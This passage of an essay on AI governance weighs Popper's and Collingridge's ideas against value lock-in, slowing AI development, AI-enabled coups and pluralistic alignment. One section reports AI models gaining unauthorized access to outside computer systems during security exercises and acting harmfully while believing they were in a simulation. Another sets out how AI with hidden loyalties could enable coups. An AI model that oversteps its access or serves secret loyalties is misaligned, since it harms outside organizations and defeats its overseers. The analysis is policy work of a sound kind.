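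Rare harms are harder to see. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that the first 500 patients included no such case. If so, the physicians would probably relax their checks before they had seen the problem.

Utah's earlier trial of a system that renews prescriptions shows how slow this kind of learning can be. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, but the trial was still in its first stage and officials had no robust evidence of benefits.

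On 24 November the same office published a draft law on AI in medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a clinician assesses the particular decision before it reaches the patient. Systems whose decisions are checked afterwards or by sampling could operate only under temporary agreements. The later stages of the acne trial would therefore remain an experiment. Popper would have approved of running trials before writing general rules, although the drafters cannot have learned much from seven weeks of acne prescriptions.

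### Tests that reached real systems

A trial can also be much larger than the people running it think. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

Anthropic did not see the effects in time. It found one January incident only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. By then the company had trained several newer models. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

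The cause was also hard to trace, even though the company had long written records of the models' reasoning. In July the company said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that they were not in one, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. A fix based on the July explanation could have addressed the wrong problem.

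The company did learn from the failures. When it recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how they would act in a real one. Trial and error worked here mainly because the models were not yet capable of much greater harm.

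### Values that nobody can change later

Now suppose a government hands its courts, police and army to AI systems and permanently fixes the values they follow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make this kind of lock-in technically possible:

1. Computers can preserve a detailed statement of values by keeping many copies and correcting errors.
2. AGI systems could interpret those values and act on them competently, without ageing or dying.
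3. If the institution running them had no serious rival, it could prevent rebellion and foreign intervention.
4. It could therefore pursue the same values for millions of years or longer.

A computer can preserve a rule much more reliably than a human government can. Popper expected people's aims to change before they could finish carrying out a blueprint, and China's leaders began dismantling collective farming within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. Suppose a computer stores several copies of a rule, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and restores whatever version most copies agree on. The yearly chance of losing the rule is about three in a million with three copies and about one in eight trillion with nine.

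Storing a rule safely does not guarantee that an AI system will follow it. The security incidents suggest that developers can't yet ensure this, so an early attempt at lock-in might fail or fix values that nobody chose. The theory also rests on limited work. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, by a proponent of the idea, admits that an earlier discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether values would still persist if several AI institutions had conflicting ones. Forethought's article gives a more than one in three chance that AI will begin improving itself explosively within ten years, and expects new ways of making institutions last to follow in quick succession.

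If such a lock-in is possible, it meets none of Popper's conditions. People could not try it on a small scale, because a version they could cancel would not be a lock-in. They could criticize the result, but nobody would have to act on the criticism.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Most countries started removing it only after 1970, when refineries and engines had long depended on it, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Ignorance was not the only obstacle, since some doctors had warned of the danger from the beginning.

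The dilemma is worse when a technology spreads quickly. If its use doubles every year and its harm takes three years to appear, eight times as many people depend on it by the time anyone notices the harm. If its use doubles every three months, 4,096 times as many people do.

Collingridge's advice was close to Popper's. He thought people should rely less on predicting a technology's effects and more on keeping it easy to correct. For AI, that could mean keeping enough trained staff to take a task back, or buying from several suppliers. This costs money every year and produces nothing visible until something goes wrong, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to cut it.

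### Slowing down

One response is to slow AI development so that trial and error can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous model would behave. He now thinks researchers could use the time well, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

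In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose is to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable AI, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

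*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same organization's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

| Measure | Delay according to Lifland (median) | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
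|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months for full automation of AI research | 126 days |

The effects are small because research continues in the meantime. During a waiting period, for example, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures adds close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. But the figures measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives and leave out any gains in safety. Six weeks of work on security could be valuable even if it delayed dangerous AI by only three days.

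A company that slows down alone may fall behind. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Lifland thinks reducing the risk enough would take many years, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible and resume it only if negotiations failed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

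Häggström's comparison is persuasive if the driver learns nothing by moving slowly, but driving very slowly may be safe if each metre makes the edge easier to see. Researchers did learn from the security incidents, but the incidents also showed that warnings can take seven months to reach the driver.

### Forbidding only what cannot be undone

A narrower response would let most development continue and prohibit only irreversible steps. Economists have a standard argument for treating such steps differently. Suppose that permanently handing a public function to AI is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80. Doing it now has an expected value of 10. If people could find out which outcome to expect by waiting a year, they would go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value would rise to 50. Waiting would then be worthwhile as long as losses from the delay did not exceed 40, but it would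 have no value if people would learn nothing during the year.

Someone has to recognize the irreversible step in advance, which is difficult when the change is gradual. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding. But companies already use AI for part of this work, so no obvious line separates acceptable help from dangerous help. He proposes using the waiting period to draw that line, which makes the prohibition a form of slowing down again.

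Someone also has to enforce the prohibition. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* raises the same worry about central power that Hanson raised about the long reflection. A central enforcer could cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. The danger is smaller if the enforcer can inspect only a few kinds of activity, such as the training of the largest models, and if its authority expires unless several governments renew it.

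### Planning further ahead

The remaining response is to decide more in advance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. This is a long plan, but it is meant to give people time to prepare and doesn't require them to agree on an ideal society.

People who plan early face the ignorance that Collingridge described. Someone writing detailed safety rules for the chatbots of 2023 might not have thought to cover models that work on a task for many hours. A better early plan specifies who will decide and what evidence should trigger a response, but leaves the response open. For example, a government could require developers to stop using a model if it leaves its test environment, without predicting how it might do so.

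The three responses work best at different times. Slowing down helps while researchers are still learning from each new model. A prohibition is most useful for the few steps that would end their chance to learn. Planning has to come first, because countries cannot negotiate an inspection treaty quickly enough once they need one.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Popper and Hayek thought utopian rulers would need force, but rulers have needed people willing to use it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and ordered an elite KGB unit to take the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

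Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others later use for government or defence. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

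AI also changes how likely an order is to be refused. Suppose an order must pass through ten officers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 11 per cent. If they are replaced by ten copies of one AI system that has the same chance of refusing, and the copies always decide alike, the chance that all ten obey is 80 per cent. Identical decisions can also protect freedom, because if developers succeed in training the system to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse. Whoever controls the training can therefore influence how every copy responds to an order, a power that no Soviet general had.

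Dictators might also learn about more of their mistakes if AI systems monitored harvests and hospitals in place of officials who hide bad news to protect their careers. They might therefore govern more competently and stay in power longer. This would weaken the argument that utopian plans fail through ignorance, but strengthen the argument against giving anyone the power to carry them out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access, which could help with the audits. The evaluators would need somewhere to report what they found, so the safeguard still depends on courts, legislators or newspapers that the conspirators do not control.

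### Whose values AI systems follow

Berlin's pluralism becomes a practical question when developers decide how an AI system should behave towards people who disagree. Researchers call work on this question pluralistic alignment. In 2025, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans how well answers from eight language models represented their views on 60 questions. On a scale where 1 means a model's answers represent every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41.

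"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three aims for AI systems. A system could cover the range of reasonable views, adopt whichever values a particular user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

All three suit advice better than government. A chatbot can explain several views on parole, but a system that decides parole cases must either release a prisoner or not. If 60 per cent of citizens would release him and the system copied their proportions, it would give him a 60 per cent chance of release, which is a lottery. It could not adopt the user's values either, because the prisoner and the victim are both affected and may want opposite things. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining their views, and Berlin argued that no such rule is neutral.

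Developers can still avoid treating their choice as final. An AI system trained on the values of British voters in 1850 would have learned only from men, and might have gone on giving wives' wages to their husbands. A fair survey of everyone alive today would not exclude anyone so obviously, but it would still miss what people come to believe later. For a system that governs, the right to revise its values may matter more than how well they match public opinion at the start.

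### Where the old critiques could mislead

An AI system cannot operate without some pattern of behaviour, and its developers give it one whether or not they have thought about the kind of society it will help to create. Leaving things alone, which critics of utopian design usually treat as the safe choice, therefore means leaving the decisions to a few companies in a hurry. The result would not be a spontaneous order in Hayek's full sense, because it would come from a handful of organizations rather than from millions of people adjusting to one another.

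Learning from failures, as Popper advised, can also come too late. If a government waits for the first permanent AI dictatorship before making rules to prevent one, nobody will be able to enforce them. In such cases, reformers have to act on arguments about what might happen, which are much less reliable than the results of a trial.

A series of careful trials can still lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen. Suppose a health service hands over acne prescriptions to AI, then eczema, then skin cancer checks. Each step passes its trial and could be undone within a year. But young doctors stop training in dermatology because there are no jobs, and twenty years later the service has too few dermatologists to reverse the whole series. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government in roughly this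 way, without any AI system seizing power.

These are good reasons to think about distant outcomes early, which Popper discouraged. They are much weaker reasons to choose an ideal society, because avoiding a disaster takes less agreement than reaching a perfect state. For example, people can agree to keep training some dermatologists even if they disagree about nearly everything else.
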